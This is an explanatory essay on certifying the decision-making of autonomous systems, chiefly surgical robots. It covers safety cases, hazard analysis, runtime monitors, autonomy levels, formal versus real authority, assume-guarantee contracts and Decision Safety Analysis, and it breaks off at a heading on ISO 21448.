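# Certifying how autonomous systems decide, and dividing authority between people and machines

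## What does a safety certificate attest, and what is decision authority?

Certification is a formal approval, by an authority or a body it recognises, stating that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aircraft, trains and medical devices generally need this approval before use. For most of its history, certification covered tools that carried out a person's decisions. Autonomous systems make decisions and act on them without direct human control, so they now make choices that certification once left to the pilot, driver or surgeon. How certification should respond is disputed. In 2021, Maria-Camilla Fiazza and Paolo Fiorini proposed certifying the decision-making of surgical robots itself, while transferring decisions from person to machine step by step.

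### Certificates and safety cases

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies with regulations, the rules that an acknowledged authority sets for safe design and operation. Standards, usually written by expert panels, give guidance on how to prove compliance. Certification is a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A certificate therefore attests that an independent body has judged the evidence sufficient to show compliance with a set of rules, which is a narrower claim than that the system is safe. It gives no assurance about properties the rules don't cover, and Fisher and colleagues found that most standards at the time contained little or nothing on autonomy.

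People hold certificates too. Craft guilds were already vouching for their members' skills in the twelfth century. Approving a machine normally assumes a competent user, but that assumption is doubtful in robotic surgery. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021), citing literature from 2009 and 2016, reports that surgical robots had no standardised training modules and that nobody could say what certification qualifies someone as a robotic surgeon.

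The evidence for a machine often reaches the assessor as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A research group at the University of York publishes a template for autonomous systems, currently *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). It starts with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. This is split into two claims, that the system is safe within the conditions its developers have defined and that it stays safe if it goes outside them. The first depends on a further claim that the developers have found and dealt with every hazardous scenario. Each claim is then broken down into smaller ones about subsystems and components, until each line of argument ends in evidence such as a test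 result or a simulation. Where the argument is weak, the developer must add a second argument about confidence, such as why the list of hazards should be considered complete.

The phrase "sufficiently safe" comes from outside the argument and is hard to define. Hawkins and colleagues report that the UK Law Commission consulted the public on three standards for self-driving cars, and none won a majority. The standards were a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, and something better than the average driver.

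Safety cases are common in regulated industries. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requests them from makers of infusion pumps, and that international standards recommend them for road vehicles and railway electronics. The paper also lists complaints about safety cases, including a tendency to confirmation bias. That complaint is understandable, because a good safety case depends on a thorough search for hazards, and the people who assemble the argument usually want the product approved.

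### From hazard to safeguard

That search is called hazard analysis. Engineers look systematically for ways a system could contribute to harm and for measures against them. They have several named methods for this, but they usually identify a hazard, trace its causes, estimate the risk, and then choose a safeguard. An autonomous insulin pump, one of the running examples in the York guidance, illustrates these steps.

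The hazard is that the patient's blood sugar rises while the pump keeps the infusion rate unchanged. The analyst next asks what could cause this. The sensor may read too low, or the pump may register the rise correctly but select the wrong rate. For each cause, the analyst estimates the risk, which combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. Severity depends heavily on circumstances. An unwarranted cut in insulin might do no lasting damage to one patient but kill another who has additional illnesses or whom no clinician is watching. Likelihood is easier to estimate for a part that wears out, because manufacturers keep failure records, than for a choice the system makes in a new situation.

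The developer can then add safeguards by changing the design, restricting the conditions of use or adding a safety requirement. Under one restriction that Hawkins and colleagues describe, if the pump loses its link to the hospital's patient records, it may not change the rate until the link returns or a health professional steps in. A safeguard can create a new hazard, as when a frozen rate leaves a rise in blood sugar untreated, so the developer must repeat the analysis after every change to the design. The risk that remains at the end is called the residual risk, and somebody has to judge it tolerable.

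Fisher and colleagues point out that this procedure often assumes a finite set of hazards that analysts can identify in advance and that stays the same over the system's life. This is a reasonable working assumption for a pump with a fixed program on a hospital ward. It becomes doubtful when the surroundings are unpredictable, and more so when the system keeps learning after its release.

### Monitors and operating domains

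A runtime monitor is a safeguard that operates only while the machine is running. It compares a measurement of the system with a limit that somebody set beforehand and responds if the limit is crossed, for example by sounding an alarm or by slowing or stopping the machine.

In the York guidance, a drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h has an on-board limit of 12 km/h, because sensors lag, drift and pick up noise, and a monitor set to the true limit would react too late. If the wind stays near the threshold, the drone could switch rapidly between "safe" and "unsafe", so the designers may make it stay in the cautious state for a minimum time. Sometimes the monitor can't measure the relevant quantity directly and needs a substitute. For example, a car approved for rain up to a certain intensity can use its automatic wipers switching to fast as the limit, provided they do so below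 that intensity.

Monitors are appealing largely because they can be much simpler than the systems they check. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, edited by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, records the discussions of a 2024 seminar whose participants thought it unlikely that engineers would ever model neural networks with mathematical proof techniques. They saw better prospects in applying those techniques to monitors and to the protective software "wrappers" around a learned component. However, a monitor of this kind detects only the crossing of a limit that someone thought to set.

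Wind and rain limits are part of a system's operating domain, the conditions (place, task, weather, patient group) in which it has been shown to be safe. Every certificate needs an operating domain because its evidence comes from particular conditions, and a test on dry roads, for example, is weak evidence of safety on ice. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) finds more generally that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the assumptions made in the reasoning as well as the physical surroundings.

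It is hard to choose how much detail to use when drawing the domain's boundary. A description of an office that lists "walls" is too coarse for a delivery robot with a laser scanner, since the scanner may miss a translucent wall. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, Hawkins and colleagues want children and adults listed separately. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Domains can also have gaps. One of their examples is an image-recognition system that looks for tumours and is usable only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because the training data cover only those ages. A 50-year-old falls outside the domain, although the scan would not make that obvious.

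The machine, or someone near it, also has to detect when the machine leaves the domain it was approved for. An agricultural robot approved for rain but not for snow will at some point be working in sleet. Designers of conventional equipment have long relied on the operator to handle cases like this. Without an operator, the machine itself has to be able to handle the unexpected.

### The cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting

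Splitting a task into the four steps roboticists commonly use helps show what else the operator used to supply. The system senses its surroundings, understands what the signals mean, decides what to do, and acts. A self-driving car, for example, collects camera and laser data, uses the data to build a model of the road with a pedestrian on it, chooses to brake rather than swerve, and applies the brakes.

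Insulin treatment shows how the steps move:

| Step | Conventional pump | Autonomous pump |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | A nurse takes a reading with a glucose meter | A sensor takes the reading |
| Understand | The nurse judges whether the level is a concern | Software classifies the level |
| Decide | The nurse sets a new rate or leaves the old one | Software selects the rate |
| Act | The pump delivers insulin | The pump delivers insulin |

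Only the last row is the same in both columns. Certifying the conventional pump mainly requires showing that it delivers the rate on its dial. Certifying the autonomous one also requires showing that it selects a suitable rate. Hawkins and colleagues count classifying a patient's vital signs as understanding, and raising the dose or leaving it alone as a decision. A wrong classification may well be the cause of a problem, but in their account the decision ultimately determines whether the outcome is safe.

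Fisher and colleagues observe that the requirements for a conventional system assume a trained pilot or driver will behave professionally, without specifying what that involves. When software makes the decisions instead, the requirements have to specify it. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, use "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They name the transfer of decisions to the machine as one cause of this gap, because the machine lacks the human operator's grasp of context.

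### Formal and real authority

Decision authority is the right to make a given decision and have it carried out. Economists studied how firms allocate it long before anyone considered giving it to software. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often very little real authority.

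Their model explains how the two come apart. A principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) face a set of possible projects that look identical at the outset. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*; for both of them, learning takes costly effort. The principal has the right to decide. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth on average only a fraction *α* of *B* to her. She approves it anyway, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. Her expected payoff is

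*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − the cost of her effort.

The middle term covers the case in which real authority passes to the agent. With probability (1 − *E*)·*e*, his preference determines the outcome, although he never has the right to decide. Given what she knows, the principal does best to approve without checking, so urging her to be more diligent will not stop her doing so unless learning also becomes easier for her. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both give the agent more real authority.

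In a hospital, the principal could be a surgeon and the agent her planning software. If hospital rules require her to approve each plan but she has no means of checking it, *E* is zero and she has only formal authority. If she could properly check one plan in five, and the software always had a plan to offer, the software would still determine four operations in five. The analogy is imperfect because the agent in the model is a person with private interests and a reluctance to work. For software, the fraction *α* can still measure how well the goal its developers gave it matches what the surgeon wants for her patient.

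Athey, Bryan and Gans apply the same reasoning to AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a principal can give a decision to a human agent or to an AI. The AI's choice may suit the principal better, but the human agent needs a motive to study the options, and having the authority to decide provides one. A principal who wants that effort is more likely to let the human agent decide, even if the choice is somewhat worse.

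### Levels of autonomy

Engineers usually describe the division of labour with an autonomy level, a step on a scale of how much of a task the machine decides and does by itself. For surgery, the common reference is the 0-to-5 scale that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2017.

| Level | What the machine does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands, as a remote-controlled robot does | The surgeon |
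| 1, robot assistance | Guides or limits a movement while the surgeon keeps continuous control | The surgeon |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a task that the surgeon has specified and started, such as a row of stitches | The surgeon decides on the task, the machine on the movements |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates plans and carries out the one the surgeon accepts | The machine proposes; the surgeon selects or approves |
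| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions and carries them out | The machine, under a qualified doctor's supervision |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs a whole procedure | The machine alone |

The engineering association SAE International has a similar six-level scale for road vehicles. A level 3 car may drive itself in a traffic jam but can require the driver to take over, while a level 4 car needs no driver within its operating domain.

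A level of autonomy is a coarse measure. Fisher and colleagues distinguish it from scope, the range of things a system does autonomously, and note that designers can often raise one by lowering the other. For example, a robot that only ever places one type of stitch might need no help with it. They left remote surgical robots out of their case studies because such systems had too little autonomy in 2020 to be worth including. *On Healthcare Robots* notes that surgeons and their teams still perform multiple functions in even the most advanced robot-assisted operations.

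The scale's second weakness, which matters more here, is that its right-hand column records only formal authority. At level 3 the surgeon approves the plan, so the decision is formally hers. Whether she actually makes it depends on what she can find out about the plan in the time she has, and that may differ completely between two robots at the same level. An approval of a robot that names only its level therefore doesn't establish who actually decides. Two questions need to be settled for any machine that makes decisions: what should the certifying authority certify, and should a person or the machine decide?

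## Why certify the way a machine decides?

*Design for Interpretability* (Fiazza and Fiorini, 2021), a short perspective paper from the University of Verona, proposes certifying a surgical robot's decision-making, which developers would have to make transparent to the surgeon or medical team. The paper contains no experiments and no worked example of a robot built this way, so the proposal depends entirely on its arguments.

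### The "how" and the "what" of safety

Developers of medical robots usually add safeguards to a finished design, such as limits on pressure and temperature wherever the robot touches a person. They can treat software similarly if they can map the program's possible states and show that no permitted state leads to a known error.

Fiazza and Fiorini think an autonomous surgical robot needs more than this, because it works in surroundings that nobody fully controls, on tasks that depend on context, and among people whose behaviour it can't restrict. Most serious errors will come from the way the system's parts fit together and from the logic of its interactions with the surgical team. Existing standards mainly cover physical contact. A level 4 robot also makes medical decisions, so in their view it is practising medicine. They expect its certification to overlap with the way medical boards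 license surgeons, but in 2021 nobody had developed a method thorough enough to become a standard.

They summarise this by saying that hazard analysis and monitoring address the "how" of safety, while the "what" is decision-making. A force monitor can detect that a robot is pulling too hard on a duct, but not that it has chosen the wrong duct to cut. The division isn't absolute, since hazard analysis can list a bad decision, such as the insulin pump's wrong rate, as a cause of harm. But listing a bad decision doesn't show that the machine decides well.

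### Who has to prove what

Fiazza and Fiorini say that current rules accept a physician's decisions by default but require developers to prove that a machine's decisions are safe. They call this disparity enormous and claim, without giving figures, that the permitted error is sometimes several orders of magnitude lower for the machine than for a person. This creates an incentive for "offsetting to the human", which means leaving a decision with a person because that makes the device easier to approve. Often this person has no better clinical information than the machine and can't meaningfully check its output, so she ends up trusting the system she is supposed to oversee. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she keeps formal authority but loses real authority.

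Some evidence suggests that approved robots work like this. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* that current level 2 and level 3 robots reduce risk by requiring the surgeon to review the automated actions and decide which ones the robot should carry out. They doubt that this will be enough at higher levels of autonomy. However, their review doesn't show that the burden of proof caused this arrangement, and a surgeon who can read a bone-cutting plan may well catch real mistakes in it.

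Fiazza and Fiorini blame the practice on a confusion between safety and responsibility. If a surgeon signs a plan she can't evaluate, a court will know whom to question, but the patient is no safer. They would therefore make the user responsible only for operating the robot as agreed, while developers and certification officers share responsibility for the system itself. (What the law says about liability is a separate matter.)

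The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee safety in a system where responsibility for violations can't be assigned precisely. This is compatible with the separation, despite the apparent contradiction, if responsibility here means tracing an error to the decision that caused it. Unless engineers know which decision went wrong, they can't correct it and can only compensate for some of its effects.

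### The human as scaffolding

Fiazza and Fiorini describe the human in systems at levels 0 to 4 as "scaffolding" for the development of a level 5 robot. The person has three roles, and taking the blame isn't one of them:

- filling in, by doing whatever the robot can't yet do as well as a human;
- supervising, by watching the system as a high-level monitor;
- providing a fallback, such as ordinary open surgery, if the robot fails critically.

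The paper compares this to learning to drive in a car with dual controls, where the instructor can take over until the learner earns a licence. The comparison assumes that the learner will eventually drive alone, and the paper likewise treats full autonomy as the goal without arguing for it. It also gives no evidence about how quickly the transfer should happen.

Its argument about supervision is stronger and doesn't depend on that destination. Monitoring has to be continuous, and an operation can last for hours. People can't stay attentive for that long unless they are actively involved, but at level 3 the surgeon only approves a plan, and at level 4 she only watches. Fiazza and Fiorini therefore want the robot to monitor itself and interrupt the surgeon when something may be going wrong. It should point her to the relevant facts and let her check with her own eyes and judgement. Her check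 is useful because a person is likely to make different mistakes from the machine. This approach requires the robot to recognise that something might be wrong, which they think is already possible even for machines in the early stages of autonomy.

### When should the user step in?

As autonomy increases, the boundary between surgeon and robot moves, and the robot makes more of the decisions. Fiazza and Fiorini want people to be able to interpret what crosses this boundary, wherever it lies. They suggest specifying it with assume-guarantee contracts, which engineers use to state what a component may rely on and what it must deliver in return.

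Such a contract can be written as a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is the set of assumptions and *G* is the set of guarantees. The robot keeps the contract if *G* holds whenever *A* holds (*A* ⇒ *G*). If *A* holds and *G* fails, the fault is on the robot's side. If *A* fails, the cause lies with the team or the surroundings, and the robot has not breached the contract even if it misses a guarantee.

Fiazza and Fiorini propose that corrective action should begin when the machine detectably breaches the contract. If a type of decision is assigned to the machine, the user shouldn't be expected to answer for it or correct it unless the machine violates the agreed meaning of the interface. They argue that the user often lacks the data to judge the machine's choice and shouldn't be given an impossible task.

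### What certification would check

The paper lists four things that certification should verify at least:

- The robot has a logically consistent hierarchy of default behaviours. For any error condition, people must be able to know in advance and with certainty what it will do, such as stop and hold its instruments still.
- It logs the data needed to recover from events that are rare but foreseeable, and it has recovery plans prepared beforehand that it can adjust quickly enough during the operation.
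- Where it draws conclusions with methods learned from data, other methods based on explicit models or medical knowledge check those conclusions independently. If a neural network labels a structure as the duct to cut, for example, an anatomical model could check whether that structure connects to the gallbladder.
- It keeps audit logs from which investigators can reconstruct its decisions and confirm what it told the user, and when.

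Only the independent check directly addresses whether a decision is correct. The others make the robot's failures predictable, recoverable or traceable. Fiazza and Fiorini acknowledge that most of the work is in validating the decision-making module and showing that the robot chooses a good course of action when it has enough information. They don't say how to do this, which is the largest gap in the proposal.

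Fiazza and Fiorini prefer modules that a person can follow directly, with any neural network restricted to components that have a meaning people understand. The alternative is to train a neural network freely and then use a second tool to probe it and explain its outputs. They would allow black boxes, whose inner workings nobody can follow, only as temporary aids during development. They offer little direct argument for this preference, but it fits their aim of tracing errors to decisions. An explanation made afterwards may be inaccurate, and engineers who rely on it could then correct the wrong thing. The paper doesn't test whether interpretable models help the people who use them.

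### An illustration: a robot that stitches bowel

The following contract is invented because Fiazza and Fiorini don't provide one. It covers a robot that sews two ends of bowel together after a surgeon removes the diseased part between them.

| Assumptions (what the robot relies on) | Guarantees (what the robot must deliver) |
|---|---|
| The surgeon has aligned the two ends | Neighbouring stitches are 3 mm apart, within 0.5 mm |
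| The camera has a clear view of both edges | Each stitch takes in 4 mm of tissue, within 0.5 mm |
| Nobody moves the bowel during a stitch | If an assumption fails, the robot stops, holds still and warns the surgeon |

Stitch spacing and the amount of tissue per stitch are realistic terms for a certificate because researchers already measure them. According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was more consistent than expert surgeons on both measures when it stitched bowel together in four pigs.

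Suppose the robot leaves a gap of 6 mm between two stitches. The camera measures the gap, the robot gives a warning, and the surgeon takes over and adds a stitch by hand. The log shows that every assumption held, so the developers know the fault lies in how the robot placed the stitch. If the log had shown that someone moved the bowel, they would have looked at the team's procedures instead.

Suppose the contract also leaves the choice of stitching technique to the robot, and the robot chooses a single layer of stitches. Surgeons commonly regard this as safe and effective, but *An alternative asymmetric figure-of-eight single-layer suture technique for bowel anastomosis* notes that it may be insecure in swollen or severely inflamed bowel, and that the surgeon might therefore change strategy during the operation. This patient's bowel is swollen, and the robot's planner does not account for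 swelling. The robot sews the single layer perfectly and meets every guarantee, but the join may leak.

The contract gives the surgeon no trigger to step in. The reason for this rule is that users lack the data to judge, but she can see the swelling. Fiazza and Fiorini's wording can be read two ways. In the body of the paper, the user "should not be expected" to intervene. On that reading, she may stop the robot but isn't to blame if she doesn't. The abstract is stricter and calls for corrective action only when someone or something has violated the interface. On the abstract's wording, she has to let a mistake she recognises go ahead.

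A defender of the stricter rule could add "the bowel isn't swollen" to the assumptions, so that the robot would have to stop. This works only because someone thought of swelling, so the contract would have the same weakness as a list of hazards. The defender could also argue that proper certification would have rejected a planner that doesn't account for swelling. That may be true, but then the rule is only as safe as the certification is complete. The robot could also ask the surgeon to look at unusual tissue, as Fiazza and Fiorini recommend, if its self-monitoring detects what its planner misses.

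The rule therefore sets a convincing limit on what users can be blamed for, but it is too strict about what they may do. If users can step in, however, they will sometimes cancel a good decision.

The rule also works only if somebody can detect a breach in time. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that in cancer surgery, an accidental cut into a tumour often goes unnoticed until laboratory results arrive hours or days later. A guarantee that the robot removes the whole tumour therefore could not trigger a response during the operation. The contract would need a substitute, such as a minimum distance from the tumour's estimated edge, and the substitute would be only as reliable as the estimate.

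### How far surgical autonomy has come

Most robots in operating rooms today make few decisions of their own. Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases and identified 49 surgical robots with clearances between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3, with none higher. The level 3 robots plan and carry out bone milling, prostate biopsies and hair follicle extraction for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3, had accompanying clinical test data.

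*Surgery 4.0* places bone milling, laser eye surgery and radiosurgery higher, at level 4, because the machine carries out the programmed treatment while the clinician only supervises. The disagreement is mostly about what the levels measure. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report that separates four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. In bone milling, software generates the plan and the robot executes it, but the surgeon selects the plan and monitors the work. Lee and colleagues' level 3 therefore better describes who decides.

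The FDA count ends in December 2023, but more recent reviews describe a similar division of labour. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* reports that surgeons keep primary authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* finds that no system has reached the highest level of autonomy. Impressive hardware can make a system seem more autonomous than it is. In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), humanoid robots removed the gallbladders of two live pigs, but a senior surgeon controlled the operation from a console.

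Laboratory robots have gone further, largely by using the kind of neural network that Fiazza and Fiorini wanted to restrict. When STAR operated on live pigs in 2022, it needed specially marked tissue, a highly controlled environment and a predetermined plan, according to The Robot Report. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learned from about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. It then operated without human intervention on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before, all outside the body, and succeeded every time. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* described eight gallbladder removals of 17 tasks each, but the team's own page for *SRT-H* says the work covered the clipping and cutting parts of the procedure. Eight successes are weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that failed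 three times in ten would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The SRT-H robot has one feature that resembles an interpretable interface. One network produces instructions in ordinary language, such as to move the robot's left gripper closer, and another turns them into movements. A surgeon can read an instruction and correct it by speaking. She can see from the instruction what the robot is about to do, but not why, because the network that produced it is a black box.

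Kilmer and colleagues came closer to the design that Fiazza and Fiorini describe. Their robot completely removed the tumours from eight hydrogel kidneys modelled on patients' scans, using 77 cuts. It aimed for a 6 mm margin of healthy tissue and missed by 1.61 mm on average. Explicit rules governed the sequence of steps, and a human checked each new plan. However, a neural network estimated the tumour's position from the visible surface, and during the deeper cuts the surrounding tissue could hide the tumour completely. A supervisor approving a plan at that stage would have little to check the network's estimate against, which is the situation Fiazza and Fiorini warned about.

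A robot controlled by a neural network has also operated on live animals. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained the network on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from four rabbits and tested it on four others. It completed the operation in three, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds each time and cutting with electric current. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

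The surgeon had all three scaffolding roles. Because the automatic phase detector agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, the surgeon filled in by pressing a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in. The surgeon also supervised and could take back control at any moment. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the network could act, and the team completed the operation by hand.

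The handovers in this experiment show how hard it is to write good assumptions. Before giving the robot control, the surgeon compared six measurements of the instruments' starting state with the range in the training recordings. In two of the three successful operations, only four of the six were within range. A contract that required all six would have stopped both operations. There were too few animals to tell whether the range was too narrow or the robot succeeded by luck.

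Yee and colleagues also found that a network that imitates a surgeon more accurately can be more dangerous. They ran five versions 16 times each in a simulator, varying how much of the image-processing network they retrained. From the least to the most retrained version, the average error in predicting the surgeon's movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained more than 10 mm from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A certifier who picked the version whose decisions best matched the surgeon's would have picked the least safe of the five.

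## Can hazard analysis and monitoring be extended to decisions?

Fiazza and Fiorini argue for certifying decisions partly because they think hazard analysis and monitoring cover only the "how" of safety. Engineers could instead keep both methods and apply them to decisions. In *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) propose Decision Safety Analysis, a way to do this for machines that work without human oversight. They found that research on checking machine decisions tends to assume that safe behaviour is already known, and their method is meant to identify it.

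### Decision Safety Analysis

Their test case is a group of small robots that deliver packages in a three-storey university building. The robots share the corridors with people, and they open doors and use the lift through the building's management system. The analysis has five steps:

1. The analysts use a model of the operating domain to identify which features of the surroundings matter to the task. For a shuttle bus about to enter a British roundabout, a cyclist to its right matters, but a pedestrian 20 m behind it doesn't.
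2. They find the points where the machine has to decide and list its options, which can involve only things it controls, such as speed and direction. They draw the task as a flow chart that separates these decisions from questions of fact, such as whether there is a blind corner ahead.
3. They combine each option with the true state of the surroundings and with the machine's belief, meaning the state recorded in its internal model.
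4. They work out the outcome of each combination and write down the harmful ones in a fixed form that gives the task, the conditions and the decision.
5. They look for the causes of the harmful combinations and add safeguards, which may be design changes (such as a second type of sensor) or safety requirements.

The fifth step uses an older method called HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. Analysts apply a list of guidewords to each part of a design to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. In Hawkins and colleagues' example of a component that detects objects, "less" could mean that it detects fewer objects than are there, and "other than" could mean that it mistakes one object for another. They recommend adding the guideword "erroneous but credible" for information that is wrong but believable.

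HAZOP-UML is a version of HAZOP for diagrams of software and robots. Osborne and colleagues found it thorough but unfocused, because it treats every point in a diagram the same way. Their method first removes the combinations that end safely, then applies the guidewords only to the points that could lead to a harmful decision.

### The robot at the blind corner

In their example, a blind corner is any place the robot can't see around, whether permanent, like a wall, or temporary, like a bag left against a desk. When a robot approaches a blind corner with an object in its path, it can keep its speed, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait. Two states of the world, two beliefs and four options make 16 combinations, and the published extract covers 14 of them.

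The table below shows eight of them. The last column, which is not in the original, shows whether the choice would have been reasonable if the robot's belief had been true.

| Row | Blind corner there? | Robot's belief | Choice | Outcome according to Osborne and colleagues | Reasonable, given the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Corner | Keep speed | Hazardous: collision | No |
| 3 | Yes | Corner | Take another route | Correct decision | Yes |
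| 5 | Yes | No corner | Keep speed | Hazardous | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | No corner | Take another route | Safe, but based on a misunderstanding | No, the detour has no purpose |
| 9 | No | Corner | Keep speed | Safe, but based on a bug in path planning | No |
| 11 | No | Corner | Take another route | Safe, but based on a bug in path planning | Yes |
| 12 | No | Corner | Stop and wait | Potentially unsafe: sudden stop | Yes |
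| 13 | No | No corner | Keep speed | Correct decision | Yes |

In rows 7, 9 and 11 the robot has a false belief but nothing bad happens, so anyone who judged it by outcomes alone would pass all three. Row 9 is the most worrying because two errors cancel out. The robot wrongly believes there is a corner, then fails to slow down for it. The same choice at a real corner would lead to the collision in row 1. In row 11 the choice is sensible and only the belief is wrong.

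For row 9, Osborne and colleagues add a requirement that the robot not detect blind corners that aren't there. This would correct the belief, but it wouldn't repair a planner that doesn't account for corners the robot has detected. The requirements for row 1 address that fault by making the robot take blind corners into account when it plans a route, slow to 0.25 metres per second as it approaches one, and give audible and visible warnings. The analysis exposes the planner's fault because it includes a row in which the fault does harm. A tester who only watched the robot in corridors without blind corners might never notice the fault.

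Row 12 shows that caution can be dangerous too. Similarly, a shuttle bus that brakes suddenly for a cyclist who isn't there could be hit from behind.

### Results and limits

The full analysis produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building's management system. One of the three requires the management system to enforce lower speeds near blind corners. This works only for permanent corners, so the robot itself has to detect the bag by the desk. It could use a depth camera to detect that its view at that spot is shorter than usual.

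Osborne and colleagues then did a full HAZOP-UML analysis of the same system for comparison. It was very time-consuming and ran to 834 lines, but it added no requirements for the robots. This is reasonable evidence that the shorter method missed little that the longer one would have found. It is weaker evidence that either method found every hazard, because the same team did both analyses from the same flow charts, and a hazard missing from the charts would probably be missing from both analyses.

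The team had tried the method on only one system, in a building whose conditions they could largely control, and they don't claim that it works more widely. They had not yet applied it to robots that share a task with people, to several robots at once, or to decisions that depend on earlier ones. In surgery, the surgeon and the robot share the work, which involves a long series of such decisions.

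The method also depends on a complete model of the operating domain, and Osborne and colleagues do not cover how to check that model. A decision table would expose the bowel-stitching robot's unsafe choice of technique only if somebody had listed swelling as a relevant condition.

Listing every condition isn't practical. If the analysts track *n* yes-or-no conditions separately and the machine has *k* options, the full table has *k* × 4ⁿ rows, because each condition can be true or false and the machine can treat it as either. With four options, the table has 16 rows for one condition, 64 for two and 4,096 for five. The analysts therefore have to judge which conditions are relevant and leave out most of them before they begin.

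### Decisions in a safety case

Hawkins and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the 2022 paper, have made decision analysis a required part of the York guidance. Developers must document the analysis and validate the resulting list of hazardous scenarios, for example by having an independent reviewer check it or by simulating other situations. They must then argue in the safety case that they analysed all the relevant decisions correctly. An assessor can therefore examine decisions within an ordinary safety case, without the separate form of certification that Fiazza and Fiorini propose.

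The guidance treats the machine's belief as a possible cause of a hazardous scenario, not as part of the scenario. A robot that keeps moving towards an object at the same speed is in a hazardous scenario whether or not it has detected the object. This is sensible for choosing safeguards, since they have to prevent the collision either way. It also means the analysis still covers bad decisions based on correct beliefs, as when the insulin pump registers a rise in blood sugar but leaves the rate unchanged.

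However, this approach makes lucky successes easier to overlook. The guidance has a similar table for a robot with an object in its path. It marks as impossible the case where the robot doesn't know about the object but changes its path to avoid it. Osborne and colleagues recorded the corresponding case at the blind corner as safe but based on a misunderstanding. The two tables also differ on stopping and waiting, which the 2022 paper usually calls safe but inefficient and the guidance calls a possible obstruction hazard. An obstruction may be harmless in an office corridor but serious in a hospital, so analysts need to decide what counts as harm before judging a decision.

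### STPA: accidents as failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) offers another way to include decisions in hazard analysis. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works. The standard manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Analysts first define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then model who or what controls each part of the system, whether people or software. They then identify unsafe control actions and work out how each could occur.

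A control action is a command, so it is close to what Osborne and colleagues call a decision. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists four ways in which one can be unsafe:

- The controller doesn't give a command that is needed.
- It gives a command that causes a hazard.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops the command too soon or applies it for too long.

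Analysts record a command together with the circumstances in which it is given. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the example of a computer that shifts a moving vehicle into park. Analysts can turn this directly into a requirement that the computer must not give that command while the vehicle is moving.

To explain an unsafe command, STPA separates the controller's beliefs from the algorithm that acts on them. Another version of *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft about to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a signal that they have touched the ground. The computer then switches off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air, and the craft crashes. The algorithm was right to switch off the thrusters after landing, but the belief that the craft had landed was false. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents also involved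 software that acted on a false sensor reading.

STPA would probably find the faulty planner at the blind corner as well. An analyst who asks why the robot might keep its speed at a real corner could answer either that it didn't detect the corner or that its algorithm ignored it. But how good the answers are depends on the analyst. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) describes STPA as systematic but relatively informal, with no automated check for inconsistencies or false assumptions about the surroundings. The paper proposes checking the analysis for consistency with a mathematical model, then using simulation to search for conditions in which its assumptions fail. Thomas has also proposed a more formal way of building scenarios, partly to help reviewers find gaps and keep new practitioners from getting stuck.

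### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

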